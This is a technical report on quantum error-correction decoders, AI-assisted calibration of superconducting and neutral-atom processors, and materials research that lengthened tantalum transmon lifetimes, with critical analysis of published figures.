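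Specialised hardware could close some of that gap, and IBM has used AI agents to design it. *AI Chip Design* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the agents cut a decoder's estimated latency 52-fold for $26. The low cost suggests engineers could try many designs before choosing one to build. But to measure the actual latency, they would have to run the circuit on a chip as syndromes arrive.

It is also hard to judge the final speed from a 52-fold improvement without knowing the starting speed. For comparison, *Hierarchical Decoding for Quantum Error Correction* (2026) cites a belief-propagation decoder that reportedly takes 24 nanoseconds per step on an FPGA. At low error rates, it takes an estimated average of less than 240 nanoseconds to complete a decoding. Neither figure covers the worst case or the whole delay from measurement to correction.

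Other IBM research suggests that AI could greatly improve on a first design. In *Agent Factories for High Level Synthesis*, Bhandwaldar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose coding agents to turn a set of computing tasks into efficient circuits. With ten agents, the designs were on average about seven times faster than the unoptimised versions. The agents had no special hardware training but repeatedly found techniques that engineers already use.

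### How many qubits a better decoder saves

The distance rule can be used to calculate how a decoder's accuracy affects the number of qubits needed. At AlphaQubit's Λ of 2.14, reaching one logical error in 10¹² cycles requires distance 63, or 7,937 physical qubits per logical qubit. If Λ were 1.56, as with plain matching, and the starting error stayed the same, it would require distance 103, or 21,217 physical qubits per logical qubit. A machine with 1,000 logical qubits would therefore need about 13 million more physical qubits with the less accurate decoder.

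The saving is smaller when the qubits are better and the competing decoder is stronger. In the Rapids simulations, Λ was 4.4 for Rapids, 3.5 for matching and about 2.5 for union-find. Rapids at distance 19 uses 721 physical qubits per logical qubit. Union-find would need about distance 31, or 1,921 qubits, to reach the same error rate, so Rapids uses 62% fewer. Matching would need about distance 23, or 1,057 qubits, so the saving over matching is only about a third.

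These savings need no change to the quantum chip, but they are limited because a decoder cannot distinguish between errors that produce the same syndrome. Suppose a line of seven qubits crosses a distance-7 patch, and flipping all seven would change the logical qubit without being detected. If four of them flip, the checks give the same results as if the other three had flipped. Three errors are normally more likely than four, so even a perfect decoder will choose the wrong explanation.

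The best decoders for the surface code are already close to this limit, so most of the remaining work is on speed. Decoders for qLDPC codes have more room to improve. In *Machine Learning Decoding of Circuit-Level Noise for Bivariate Bicycle Codes*, a neural network tested on the 72,12,6 code made almost five times fewer logical errors than a standard method, but about five times more than a decoder that finds the most likely error.

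Decoders can also use information that the electronics normally discard when they round each measurement's continuous signal to 0 or 1. In a distance-3 experiment cited in *Hierarchical Decoding for Quantum Error Correction*, the logical error rate fell by up to 6.8% when the decoder took into account how clear each signal was.

A burst that corrupts more qubits than the code can handle is beyond the help of any decoder.

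## Laboratory trials: AI that calibrates and steers quantum processors

Calibration prevents some of the errors that a decoder would otherwise have to correct, by giving each qubit the right control signals. Physicists have to find these signals by experiment, and several laboratories now use AI for part of that work. Their trials are better evidence about speed than simulations are, because they include the time that real measurements take.

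### Bringing up a processor

Superconducting qubits vary slightly when manufactured, so physicists know only roughly which settings a new chip needs. Once the chip is cold, they find the exact values step by step.

| Step | What physicists do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | Send in microwaves at different frequencies and look for a dip in the signal | The frequency at which to read the qubit |
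| Spectroscopy | Drive the qubit at different frequencies | The frequency that moves it from 0 to 1 |
| Rabi measurement | Apply longer or stronger pulses and watch the qubit swing between 0 and 1 | The pulse that flips it exactly once |
| T1 measurement | Put the qubit in 1, wait, then read it | How long it keeps its energy |
| Ramsey measurement | Apply two half-flips with a wait between them | T2, and a more exact frequency |
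| Two-qubit tuning | Vary the coupling and frequencies of two neighbours during a gate | The settings for that gate |

On many chips, a small magnetic field controls each qubit's frequency. Physicists also look for the qubit's sweet spot, the field strength at which small fluctuations hardly change the frequency and T2 is longest.

The calibration steps depend on one another. *Quantitative Rules for Parallel Calibration and Drift-Resilient Maintenance* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow for a 66-qubit chip that starts with rough readout settings, uses them to tune the qubits, and then uses the tuned qubits to improve the readout. The workflow then sets the couplers, circuits that switch the interaction between neighbouring qubits on and off. This disturbs the single-qubit gates, so the workflow retunes them before tuning the two-qubit gates.

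Ordinary scripts already do much of this. According to *First Practical Experiences Integrating Quantum Computers with HPC Resources* (2025), a 20-qubit machine in a computing centre recalibrates itself fully in 100 minutes, or less thoroughly in 40. It ran for more than 100 days without manual calibration. Wu and colleagues' automated workflow cut the average single-qubit error on a chip with 337 working qubits to 1.1%, from 2.3% after manual calibration. AI therefore has to improve on existing automation as well as on manual calibration.

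### Why the settings drift

Physicists have to repeat the calibration because the right settings change. The temperature of the control electronics varies, and microscopic defects near a qubit can shift its frequency. Wu and colleagues tracked part of their chip for about two days. A qubit's frequency typically moved by 31 kilohertz in an hour, or about seven parts in a million. They estimate that this adds an error of about 0.004% to a single-qubit gate, which is 4% of the total error they allow for it. If the frequency wanders at random, the added error grows in proportion to time and reaches that total in about a day.

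In *High-Precision Calibration Workflow Achieves Above 99.9% CZ Gate Fidelity* (2026), physicists tracked six two-qubit gates for nine hours with recalibration every half hour and for nine hours without it. Recalibration lowered the average error, with the largest improvement in the qubits that fluctuated most.

*Millisecond-Scale Calibration and Benchmarking of Superconducting Qubits* (2026) describes a much faster calibration loop that runs on an FPGA. The loop recalibrated a gate in about 31 milliseconds and repeated this every 290 milliseconds for six hours. Gate errors fell, and the remaining errors rose and fell with the rate at which the qubit was losing energy. Recalibration cannot remove errors caused by this energy loss, which comes from the qubit and its surroundings rather than the control signals.

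### Steering Willow with its own error signals

Physicists normally have to stop a computation to recalibrate the processor, but Google's researchers found a way to get the information needed for calibration from error correction. A badly set pulse causes errors, which show up in the detection events that a decoder reads. *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025), since published in *Nature*, describes a program that adjusts the settings to make detection events rarer.

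For every setting, the program stores a best guess and a range to explore around it. In each round of learning, or epoch, it draws about 40 sets of values from these ranges, changing every setting slightly at once. Willow then runs 100,000 cycles of error correction with each set. Sets that produce fewer detection events earn a higher reward, and the program moves its best guesses towards them.

Logical errors measure success more directly, but they are too rare to give quick feedback, especially in large codes. They also can't be measured directly during a real computation, because nobody knows the correct logical state. Detection events are frequent, and they show where the problem is because each check responds only to nearby gates. In an experiment with 1,582 settings, each check depended on about 300 of them. Detection events are also closely linked to logical errors. At distance 5,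 the scaling rule predicts that a 1% drop in detection events brings a 3% drop in logical errors, and Google's measurements roughly agreed.

The researchers first tested whether the program could improve a chip that experts had already spent several days tuning. In repeated runs on two distance-5 codes, it cut the logical error rate by about another 20%. By the scaling rule, this corresponds to a drop of only about 7% in physical errors, but the same drop has a greater effect in a larger code. If software alone cut Willow's original physical errors by 7%, a logical qubit with an error rate of one in 10¹² per cycle would need distance 57 instead of 63. It would then use 6,497 physical qubits instead of 7,937, or 18% fewer.

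The paper also reports a record for the distance-7 surface code of 0.077% logical errors per cycle, about half the 2024 rate of 0.143%. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the improvement. With the same matching decoder for both experiments, the error rate fell from 0.227% to 0.142%, and a 20% gain from reinforcement learning would explain a little under half of that drop. A better decoder then lowered the rate to 0.077%.

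In another test, the researchers deliberately made some of the settings drift. Compared with fixed settings, the program's adjustments lowered the average logical error rate by 24% and made it 2.4 times more stable. When the researchers also updated the decoder, the gains rose to 31% and 3.5 times. "Stability" here refers to how much the logical error rate varied, not how long the logical qubit lasted. The decoder updates relied on saved data with known logical outcomes, which would not be available during a real computation, so the 2.4-fold figure better indicates what the method can do live.

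The program took about 130 epochs to respond to a sudden change. Each epoch lasted between one and ten minutes, so a response took roughly 2 to 22 hours. The error-correction cycles take only about four seconds per epoch, so without other delays the program would respond in under nine minutes. Most of the delay comes from the equipment around the processor. In *Towards a quantum computer that learns from its errors*, Sivak and Klimov (2026) therefore name faster communication between the program and the processor as a next step.

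Google has not yet steered a processor through a single long computation. In the experiments, Willow kept preparing a fresh logical state, so trying a bad setting did no harm. In a long computation, every bad trial would add errors to the result. Simulations suggest that the benefit of steering outweighs these added errors if the drift takes more than about 150 epochs to complete one swing. They also suggest that the number of epochs does not grow with the size of the code, up to distance 15 and nearly 39,000 settings. The program cannot respond to sudden bursts of errors, such as those from high-energy particles, because they end too quickly.

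The ability to calibrate during a computation matters most for long calculations. Google's proposed 18-minute attack on ECC-256 could run between two calibrations, but a week-long attack on RSA-2048 would need calibration while it runs if the settings drift out of range in about a day.

### A language agent on 112 qubits

Google's program fine-tunes a processor that already works, while a group in Beijing used a language model for the earlier job of getting a new chip to work. In *Vibe Calibration*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary scripts fail when a signal looks unusual, and that experts then rely on unwritten knowledge. The group wrote this knowledge into "Skills", decision trees with measurement commands, tests for accepting a result and instructions for what to do if a result fails. For example, if a Rabi measurement suggests that the pulse is driving the wrong transition,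 the agent goes back to spectroscopy.

The group built up the Skills in stages. On a single qubit, an expert reviewed every step. On a 16-qubit chip, the agent worked alone and called an expert when it met an unknown error, and each solution went into the Skills. The group then moved to a 112-qubit chip. The agent ran on a version of the open-weight model Qwen that the researchers had trained further on 120 examples of decisions from supervised calibrations.

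The AI system calibrated 108 of the 112 qubits in a 4.7-hour session. Checking the wiring took 1.2 hours, calibrating the qubits 3.1 hours, and the final measurements and report 0.4 hours. The time for wiring checks includes reconnecting cables by hand, although Xu and colleagues describe the session as free of human intervention. They base their claim of a four- to fivefold speed-up on their estimate that an expert would need 18 to 24 hours for the same job.

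A direct comparison on 16 randomly chosen qubits gives firmer evidence. The agent took 0.6 hours and an expert took 3.8. Their results agreed within the measurement uncertainty on 14 of the qubits. On the other two, the agent chose a different readout strength from the expert and got slightly better gates. But the comparison involved only one expert and one chip, and the group had developed the agent for chips of this design.

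The agent's calibration of the full chip was less complete than the experts'. The median T1 was almost the same, at 96.2 microseconds for the agent and 95.7 for the experts, but the median T2 was 7.9 microseconds for the agent and 14.4 for the experts. The experts had set each qubit to its sweet spot, while the agent did not finely tune the magnetic field and so measured T2 near the sweet spot rather than at it. The qubits were no worse, but a computation with the agent's settings would lose phase information faster. A fair comparison would include the time needed to finish this tuning.

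The agent also did not tune two-qubit gates or correct for interference between control signals. The group leaves both to future work. Two-qubit gates usually have the highest error rates, and error correction uses them in every cycle. The 4.7 hours therefore cover only the first part of preparing a processor for error correction.

Most of the time saved came from running without breaks and diagnosing problems in under a second. The measurements did not get faster, so a faster model would save little more time. Even if the qubit calibration and final report took no time, the wiring checks would still take 1.2 of the 4.7 hours.

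The choice of model made a large difference. The main model followed an unfamiliar Skill for a different chip in all six trials, while a smaller model repeated the procedure from its training instead. Kimi K2.6, which the group had not trained for the task, made 69 tool calls and still did not reliably run the requested experiment.

Agents can also work from less specialised instructions. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Superconducting Qubit Experiments*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the manuals for their laboratory at the University of Chicago, and the model wrote its own control code. It also reproduced a qubit measurement from its description in a journal article.

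### Ninety days with a neutral-atom machine

Neutral-atom machines need different maintenance because the lasers that control the atoms drift in frequency, power and direction. *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a 90-day trial, also in Beijing, in which a language agent maintained such a machine using the same approach of written Skills.

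In a typical maintenance round, the agent checked that each laser was at its expected frequency and that atoms were loading into the array. It then calibrated the pulses that prepare the atoms and aligned the lasers that make atoms interact. To test the alignment, it measured how strongly a laser beam shifted the energy of the atoms in each row and column, moved a mirror slightly and measured again. In separate tasks, it tuned the six settings of a two-qubit gate. Ordinary software outside the language model limited how far the mirrors could move in one step.

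The agent logged 877 "engagements", about ten a day. An engagement could be a full maintenance round or a single reading, so the total does not measure how much work the agent did. People started the engagements with their instructions and handled anything outside the written procedures. The trial shows that an agent can remain useful in a working laboratory for three months under supervision. Guo and colleagues did not run a controlled comparison of decisions, human effort or output, so it is unclear whether the agent was faster or more accurate than the laboratory's usual methods.

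Some of the difficulties were ordinary laboratory problems. When the agent wrote its own data-fitting script, it sometimes reported a failed fit as a failed experiment. Its decisions became more consistent after the researchers made it use the laboratory's existing routine, which tries a fit several times. In another case, a laser went from 107 to 565 megahertz away from its expected frequency in seven seconds because someone was adjusting it by hand, which the agent could not have known from the readings.

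### What limits faster calibration

A quantum measurement gives only a 0 or a 1, so measuring a probability takes many repetitions, or shots. With about 1,000 shots, an estimate near 50% is uncertain by about 1.6 percentage points. Making it ten times more precise takes a hundred times as many shots. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI meets quantum information* that any learning method that relies on such measurements has the same limit. A better experiment can reduce the number of shots. For example, physicists often apply the same pulse many times in a row so that a small error adds up and becomes easy to see.

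The number of shots can grow very quickly with the number of qubits. *Learning Lindblad Dynamics of a Superconducting Quantum Processor* (2026) measured in detail how five idle qubits lose information and affect one another. The experiment used four starting states and three kinds of measurement for each qubit, 31 waiting times, and 100 shots for every combination. The total was 4⁵ × 3⁵ × 31 × 100, or about 770 million shots, which took 14 hours. A sixth qubit would multiply the number of shots by 12 and make the experiment take a week. Routine calibration avoids this growth by measuring one or two qubits at a time, but it can miss errors that involve several qubits.

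Resetting the qubits between shots also takes time. The simplest method is to wait until each qubit has lost its energy, which takes several times T1. On the 112-qubit chip, waiting five times T1 would take about half a millisecond, thousands of times longer than a gate. Better qubits have a longer T1, so the wait is longer too. Physicists have found ways around it, such as measuring the qubit and flipping it if it is in 1. Werninghaus, Egger and Filipp (2020), in *High-speed calibration and characterization of superconducting quantum processors without qubit reset*, skipped the reset and used the result of each measurement as the starting state for the next. Compared with waiting, this made tests of single-qubit gates 20 times faster and tests of two-qubit gates 8 times faster. AI might find more such shortcuts.

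Calibrating many qubits at the same time saves far more time. Wu and colleagues note that a full set of single-qubit calibrations can take 30 minutes per qubit, or about 50 hours for 100 qubits calibrated one after another. They calibrated all the single-qubit gates on their chip at once with almost no loss of accuracy. Two-qubit gates were more sensitive to crosstalk, in which a control pulse for one part of the chip disturbs another. When the couplers in use were only two steps apart on the chip, the average error from imperfect control was 0.91%, compared with 0.54% for gates calibrated alone. At four steps it fell to 0.61%, so they adopted that spacing.

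Crosstalk forces a laboratory to calibrate two-qubit gates in batches, but a larger chip of the same design should not need many more batches, because the batching rule depends only on the distance between neighbours. The classical equipment also limits the speed-up from working in parallel. Preparing pulses, sending instructions, collecting data and fitting curves all add some time for every qubit, even when the measurements run together, so the speed-up levelled off at about 29-fold for single-qubit calibrations and 20-fold for two-qubit ones.

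One measurement of qubit frequency added 1.86 seconds per qubit, or about three minutes for 100 qubits and nearly 11 days for the 500,000 qubits in Google's design for a code-breaking machine. The settings would drift long before the measurement ended. Engineers could avoid this by giving each part of the machine its own electronics and software, so the limit comes from equipment and design, not physics.

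### How much development time calibration saves

Xu and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 18 to 24 hours for the calibration, or two to three working days. If the chip took twelve weeks to arrive, as in the earlier illustration, cutting the calibration to 4.7 hours would shorten the whole cycle by only 3% or 4%. The saving would be larger for a laboratory that tests many chips or takes weeks to tune each processor for error correction. None of the three trials measured the length of a development cycle.

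Recalibration also uses machine time. *Qubit Health Analytics and Clustering for HPC-Integrated Quantum Processors* (2025) draws on 250 days of daily calibrations of a 20-qubit processor. If a full daily calibration takes 100 minutes, it uses 7% of the machine's time. Making it instant would give researchers about 7.5% more time for experiments.

The effect on experts' time is much larger. In the 16-qubit comparison, the expert spent about 14 minutes on each qubit. At that rate, 10,000 qubits would take nearly 2,400 hours, more than a working year, and the first settings would be out of date long before the expert finished. Machines of that size therefore need automation, whether or not it speeds up their development. Ordinary scripts will do some of this work. Agents are most useful for the unusual cases that scripts cannot handle, and using them there would free experts to work on the next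 design. In Beijing, a Skill based on an engineer's notebook has already let a non-expert check 14 signal lines, a job that normally needs an expert's sustained attention.

Better calibration could also speed up development by helping physicists tell a faulty chip from poor settings. If a gate still performs badly with the best possible settings, the fault probably lies in the chip. Physicists who learn this in a day instead of a month can change the next design before they send it to the factory. This could matter more than the hours saved on calibration, but nobody has measured the effect yet.

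A controlled trial would have to compare an agent, an expert team and the best existing scripts on the same chips, in random order, because a chip can change between calibrations. Google's team partly accounted for this by regularly measuring the original settings alongside the new ones. All three should also have to reach the same standard, such as a given two-qubit gate error across the whole chip or a given logical error rate. Otherwise an agent could finish sooner by leaving the tuning incomplete, as happened with T2 on the 112-qubit chip.

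The trial would need to count every hour that people spend reconnecting cables, answering the agent's questions, checking its results and writing its Skills. It should last for weeks to cover drift and equipment failures. Guo and colleagues also call for standard measures of decision quality, safety, human intervention and output. To learn whether AI shortens development, researchers would have to follow several generations of chips, recording the time from each chip's first cooling to a finished design for the next chip, and how much better the next chip was.

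## The record of materials research: longer-lived qubits

Calibration cannot stop a qubit from losing energy to the material around it. *2D transmons with lifetimes and coherence times exceeding 1 millisecond* (Bland, Bahrami et al., 2025) attributes roughly half of the logical errors in Google's distance-7 experiment to single qubits losing their energy or phase. If better materials removed those errors, a highly reliable logical qubit would need nearly three-quarters fewer physical qubits.

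Pham, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) write in *Materials for Quantum Information Science* that coherence times have grown about a millionfold since physicists demonstrated an early superconducting qubit in 1999. Better circuit designs brought much of that gain, but the researchers argue that materials now limit coherence times.

### Where the energy goes

Google and IBM both use a superconducting qubit called a transmon. It consists of metal pads connected by a Josephson junction, which is two pieces of superconductor separated by an extremely thin insulating layer. Electrical energy oscillates in this circuit billions of times a second, and the 1 state has one more quantum of energy than the 0 state.

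The superconducting metal loses almost no energy. But the electric field between the pads also passes through the substrate (the crystal under the circuit), the oxide that forms on the metal, and any residue left from fabrication. If anything in these materials absorbs the qubit's quantum of energy, the qubit drops from 1 to 0.

The main causes are two-level systems, microscopic defects that can switch between two states. Physicists first studied them in glass, to explain how it conducts heat. In a disordered material such as an oxide, an atom or a small group of atoms may shift between two nearby positions. If the energy difference between the positions matches the qubit's energy, the defect can absorb that energy. A strong microwave signal saturates these defects, so they absorb a smaller share of it. A qubit holds at most one quantum of energy, so it gets little of this protection.

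Physicists describe the loss by a quality factor, Q = ωT1, where ω is 2π times the qubit's frequency. Bland and colleagues' best qubit had a frequency of 2.407 gigahertz and a Q of 25.4 million. Dividing 25.4 million by 2π × 2.407 × 10⁹ gives a lifetime, T1, of 1.68 milliseconds. At 5 gigahertz, the same Q would give only 0.81 milliseconds, so a low-frequency qubit can have a longer lifetime than a high-frequency one without having a higher Q.

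The losses from different materials add up:

1/Q = Σ pᵢ tan δᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the electric field's energy in material i, and tan δᵢ, the loss tangent, measures how readily that material absorbs energy. In a tantalum circuit on sapphire, the sapphire holds most of the field energy and limits Q to about 7.7 million, which corresponds to a loss of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. The surface layers are nanometres thick, but their loss tangent is thousands of times higher than sapphire's. If they hold 0.018% of the energy and have a loss tangent of 7.2 × 10⁻⁴, a value measured on cleaned tantalum, they contribute as much loss as the sapphire.

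Together the two losses give a Q of 3.8 million, or a T1 of 0.15 milliseconds at 4 gigahertz. Replacing the sapphire with a perfect substrate would only double T1, to 0.31 milliseconds, because the surface loss would remain. This is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, with losses in place of tasks. Real qubits last somewhat longer than this calculation predicts, because even one quantum of energy partly saturates the defects that absorb it.

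### How much a longer lifetime helps

Energy loss during a gate of length t causes an average error of about t/(3T1). Bland and colleagues tested gates on a qubit with a T1 of 0.56 milliseconds. For a 40-nanosecond gate, the formula gives 24 errors per million gates, but they measured 64. They attribute the excess to drift in the control electronics and in the qubit's frequency.

The table shows what would happen to this gate if only T1 changed and the other errors stayed at 40 per million. The T1 in the first row is roughly the lifetime for large processors that Princeton used as a comparison.

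| T1 | Errors per million from energy loss | Total errors per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 ms | 190 | 230 |
| 0.56 ms (measured) | 24 | 64 |
| 1.68 ms | 8 | 48 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 40 |

The first eightfold increase in lifetime cuts the total error 3.6-fold, while the next threefold increase cuts it by only a quarter. Shorter gates leave less time for energy loss, but errors rose again when gates were shorter than 40 nanoseconds because the faster pulses caused more leakage.

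This makes some claims for the new qubits look optimistic. Andrew Houck, one of the project's leaders, said in Princeton University's *Princeton's new quantum chip built for scale* that putting Princeton's components into Willow would make the processor work 1,000 times better. By the scaling rule, a thousandfold drop in logical errors at distance 7 requires every physical error rate to fall 5.6-fold. If lost energy and phase cause half the physical errors, even perfect coherence would only halve the total, and logical errors would fall 16-fold. Halving physical errors cuts logical errors a thousandfold only at distance 19, which takes 721 qubits, about seven times as many as Willow has.

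### From a chemist's suggestion to a millisecond

Most transmons used aluminium and niobium until Robert Cava, a Princeton chemist with no background in quantum computing, suggested tantalum. He had heard a talk by Nathalie de Leon, who studies materials for quantum devices, and the two had kept discussing what qubits could be made of. Tantalum survives the harsh acids that remove contamination left by fabrication, and it usually has fewer of the surface defects that absorb energy.

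*New material platform for superconducting transmon qubits* (Place, March 2020) reported that replacing niobium with tantalum on a sapphire substrate gave qubit lifetimes above 0.3 milliseconds. The journal version followed in 2021. In May 2021, *Transmon qubit with relaxation time exceeding 0.5 milliseconds* described how a Chinese group passed half a millisecond by dry-etching the tantalum. The group also made the same design in niobium, aluminium and tantalum, and tantalum performed best.

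Tantalum is difficult to grow because its films form in two crystal structures, and on common substrates at room temperature they usually take the β form, which becomes superconducting only at much lower temperatures than the α form. *Tantalum as a base material for superconducting integrated circuits* (Zikiy, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to get α-tantalum: heating the substrate, adding a thin layer of another metal, baking the finished film, or growing it below 50 kelvin. Researchers agree that oxygen promotes the β form but still do not know exactly how a film ends up with one structure rather than the other.

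The Princeton researchers next looked for what was limiting their tantalum devices. For *Disentangling Losses in Tantalum Superconducting Circuits*, Crowley, McLellan and colleagues (2023) made 105 resonators on 24 chips. Resonators are simpler circuits that store microwave energy but have no Josephson junction. The team varied three things:

- **Signal strength.** Defects saturate under a strong signal, so loss that disappeared at high power came from two-level systems.
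- **Temperature.** Between 0.1 and 0.5 kelvin, warming reduced the loss at low power because heat also saturates the defects. Above 0.5 kelvin, the loss rose steeply as heat broke up the paired electrons that carry the supercurrent.
- **Size.** Larger circuits have less of their field in the surface layers. Loss fell as the circuits grew, then levelled off, and the remaining loss came from the sapphire.

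The surface and the sapphire contributed comparable amounts of loss. Princeton's news article overstates the result by attributing most of the loss to the sapphire. The sapphire's loss was about ten times higher than in other measurements of the same material. Crowley and colleagues therefore suspected that it came from a damaged layer within 50 micrometres of the sapphire's surface rather than from the whole crystal.

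The team then replaced the sapphire with very pure silicon. They stripped the silicon of its oxide, moved it into a vacuum chamber within 15 minutes and deposited the tantalum at 600 to 650°C. With a poorer vacuum, some of the tantalum formed in its β phase or reacted with the silicon. If the silicon substrate were the only source of loss, Q would be at least 53 million, about seven times the limit for sapphire.

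Once qubits lost less energy to the substrate, it became visible that a problem in the junction was making many of them lose their phase sooner than their energy. Making the junctions in a cleaner vacuum raised the average phase coherence time, measured with a pulse that cancels slow drift, from 0.45 to 1.2 times the energy lifetime (T1). Stray microwave photons in the readout circuit remained a major source of noise.

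### Where five years went

The first tantalum results appeared in March 2020, the loss measurements 34 months later in January 2023, and the silicon qubits 26 months after that, in March 2025. *Nature* published the silicon result in November 2025, more than seven months after the preprint. The time from Cava's suggestion to the first device is less clear, because Princeton dates de Leon's talk only to a few years before 2021.

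None of the papers records how the researchers spent those years, but the methods section of Bland and colleagues' paper gives an idea of how long some steps took. At their deposition rate, 200 nanometres of tantalum grows in about 11 minutes, and the wafer then cools for several hours. Most of the cleaning, patterning and junction steps take between a few minutes and three hours. The team measured each of 45 qubits for at least three days. That would take at least 135 days if they measured one qubit at a time, or at least 27 days if they measured the nine chips one after another, with all the qubits on a chip running together. In another test, they left a device in air for 65 days to see whether the growing oxide increased the device's loss.

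These waits account for only months of the five years. Much of the rest probably went on developing the process through repeated attempts. According to The Quantum Insider's *Tantalum, Silicon, and a Cross-Disciplinary Bet that Paid Off*, the move to silicon required improving deposition, removing sources of contamination and avoiding new layers that absorb energy. If we assume that one round of making, cooling and measuring took two weeks, five years would allow 130 rounds. An AI that chose experiments better could reduce that number without making any single round faster.

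### Records and full processors

The Princeton lifetime still appears to be the transmon record. Zikiy and colleagues treated it as the record in June 2026, and Pham and colleagues called it the cutting edge in September. By Princeton's count, it was three times better than the previous laboratory best. The Quantum Insider's figure of ten times does not fit the half-millisecond result from 2021. For phase coherence, Aalto University's *New quantum record* (July 2025) reported one millisecond, compared with about 0.6 milliseconds before.

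The record lifetime of 1.68 milliseconds was the best measurement of one qubit. That qubit, which had the lowest frequency of the 45 in the study, averaged 1.00 milliseconds over 88 hours. The average across all 45 was 0.45 milliseconds, which excludes nine other qubits on the same chips that did not work well enough to include.

Large processors have been catching up with the Princeton average. *Half-Integer Spectral Zeros for Leakage Suppression in Fast Transmon Pulses* (2026) reports an average T1 of 0.264 milliseconds for IBM's 156-qubit ibm_kingston in April 2026, though it had fallen to 0.240 milliseconds three days later. Assuming those qubits run at about 4.5 gigahertz, 0.264 milliseconds corresponds to a Q of 7.5 million, compared with the Princeton average of 9.7 million. On that assumption, about half of the difference in lifetime would come from frequency rather than materials.

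Tantalum has been tested less on multi-qubit chips. Zikiy and colleagues found few such processors, one of which had 13 qubits and a median T1 of just over 0.1 milliseconds. A processor needs couplers, control lines and often a second chip facing the first, all of which can add surfaces that absorb energy. The Chinese group tested part of this effect with a two-chip transmon that had more of its field at the surfaces, and concluded that loss at interfaces was still the main problem.

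Bland and colleagues argue that their design should transfer easily because it changes the materials but not the circuit, and silicon is already the chip industry's standard material. That makes adoption plausible, but someone still has to show that the qubits keep their long lifetimes on a chip with a hundred or more of them connected.

### What AI has contributed so far

Nobody has credited AI with any of these coherence records. A chemist suggested the metal, loss measurements pointed to the substrate, and the methods that Bland and colleagues describe include no machine learning. AI has helped with smaller, peripheral tasks in this work.

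One is identifying defects from measurements. In *Accelerated characterization of two-level systems in superconducting qubits via machine learning*, Pathapati, Mansikkamäki and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 35,000 simulated images. Each image shows how a qubit responds to pulses of different frequencies and lengths, and a nearby defect adds extra features to the image. The network accurately estimated the defect's frequency and its coupling to the qubit, but was less reliable at estimating how long the defect kept its energy and phase. It failed on noisy images until the researchers retrained it on noisy examples.

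Every image contained one defect, and the simulated qubits had lifetimes of 1 to 10 microseconds, far shorter than today's. The study used no data from a real chip. Such a network could help a laboratory find bad qubits quickly, but it would not reveal what the defects are made of.

A second project used machine learning to choose materials. Niobium forms an oxide that contains many two-level systems, and a thin metal cap can keep oxygen away from the niobium. Chaudhari, Méndez and colleagues (2025) considered 27 metals as possible caps in *Active-Learning Inspired Ab Initio Theory-Experiment Loop Approach for Management of Material Defects*. They calculated how strongly each metal and its oxide hold oxygen, tested six caps in the laboratory, and fitted a simple statistical model that predicts whether niobium oxide will form. They used the model to choose which metals to test next and updated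 it with each result.

It correctly predicted the behaviour of zirconium, hafnium, titanium, molybdenum and iridium, but was wrong about tungsten. The researchers also found that they could predict the outcome well from a single number, the energy released when a metal forms its oxide. That is a lot to learn from about a dozen tests, but the experiments used X-rays to look for oxide and did not measure qubit lifetimes.

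Reducing the oxide does not always lengthen a qubit's lifetime. Bland and colleagues expected that covering tantalum with a noble metal would remove the largest remaining loss. Pham and colleagues, however, cite a test in which gold and gold–palladium caps made no significant difference, apparently because oxide on the etched side walls mattered more than oxide on top.

Automation has gone further in circuit design, which needs no fabrication. Feldmeier and Walter (2026), in *Physical Design Automation for Planar Superconducting Quantum Chips*, report that a team takes days to weeks to lay out, check and simulate a chip with only 20 to 30 qubits, and must repeat the manual layout if the architecture changes. Their software automates the layout and wiring. Eriksson, Splitthoff and colleagues (2025), in *Automated, physics-guided, multi-parameter design optimization for superconducting quantum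 devices*, describe a method that automatically adjusts a circuit's dimensions until the simulated circuit reaches its target frequencies. Both are closer to conventional engineering software than to AI scientists.

Language models can run such a loop too. In *zenDot* (2026), a model proposed changes to semiconductor qubits and a physics simulator calculated the results. Six proposals raised one device's figure of merit by 36%. Design tools like these can also lengthen T1 by moving the electric field away from surfaces. However, larger gaps and pads take up more of the chip, and the materials still absorb energy as readily as before.

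### Why materials are harder to search than codes

IBM tested about 200,000 candidate error-correcting codes in 140 hours. Bland and colleagues worked for years on a paper that reports 57 qubits. They had to fabricate and cool each qubit before they could measure its lifetime.

The results are also noisy. Across the 45 qubits in the main set, the standard deviation of Q was about 23% of the average, even though the team was trying to make them all equally well. To detect a 10% improvement at the usual threshold of two standard errors, a laboratory would need about 40 qubits from each process, which means at least seven six-qubit chips. It could detect a doubling of Q with a single chip. The step-by-step improvement that works so well for code searches is therefore much slower here than looking for large jumps.

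Fabrication steps also interact. Hydrofluoric acid removes oxides that absorb energy, but it can put hydrogen into the metal, where the hydrogen forms compounds that cause a different kind of loss. Crowley and colleagues found that one acid treatment roughly doubled the thickness of the tantalum oxide without increasing the loss, possibly because it also removed carbon contamination. An AI given only the final qubit lifetime could not tell whether two effects had cancelled out.

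The defects are very hard to see because they sit in layers a few nanometres thick, often buried under metal. Pham and colleagues conclude that, on every kind of hardware they reviewed, researchers cannot yet quantitatively link a specific atomic structure to a change in coherence. *Material Loss Model Calibration for Tantalum Superconducting Resonators* (2025) likewise calls the losses in the best tantalum devices "poorly understood". An AI therefore has no reliable simulator for testing candidate materials, although it has one for testing error-correcting codes.

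*Leveraging Machine Learning Force Fields (MLFFs) to Simulate Large Atomistic Systems* (2025) proposes using machine learning to approximate the forces between atoms, so that a computer can simulate much larger pieces of material than exact quantum calculations allow. Such simulations could suggest what the defects are, but experiments would still have to confirm which of them matter in a working qubit.

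Results from different laboratories are hard to combine because there are no standard processes. Two groups may use the same metal but different machines, acids and cleaning steps, and both papers may omit the detail that made their results differ.

### Where AI could save time

The history of tantalum also shows where AI could have helped. Physicists had tried tantalum circuits before, with limited success, and chemists knew that the metal resists acid. An AI with knowledge of both fields might have suggested tantalum earlier. It might equally have suggested hafnium, rhenium or a nitride instead, which others had also tried. But even a short list of candidates could have helped, because a laboratory can test half a dozen metals and a large improvement is easy to detect.

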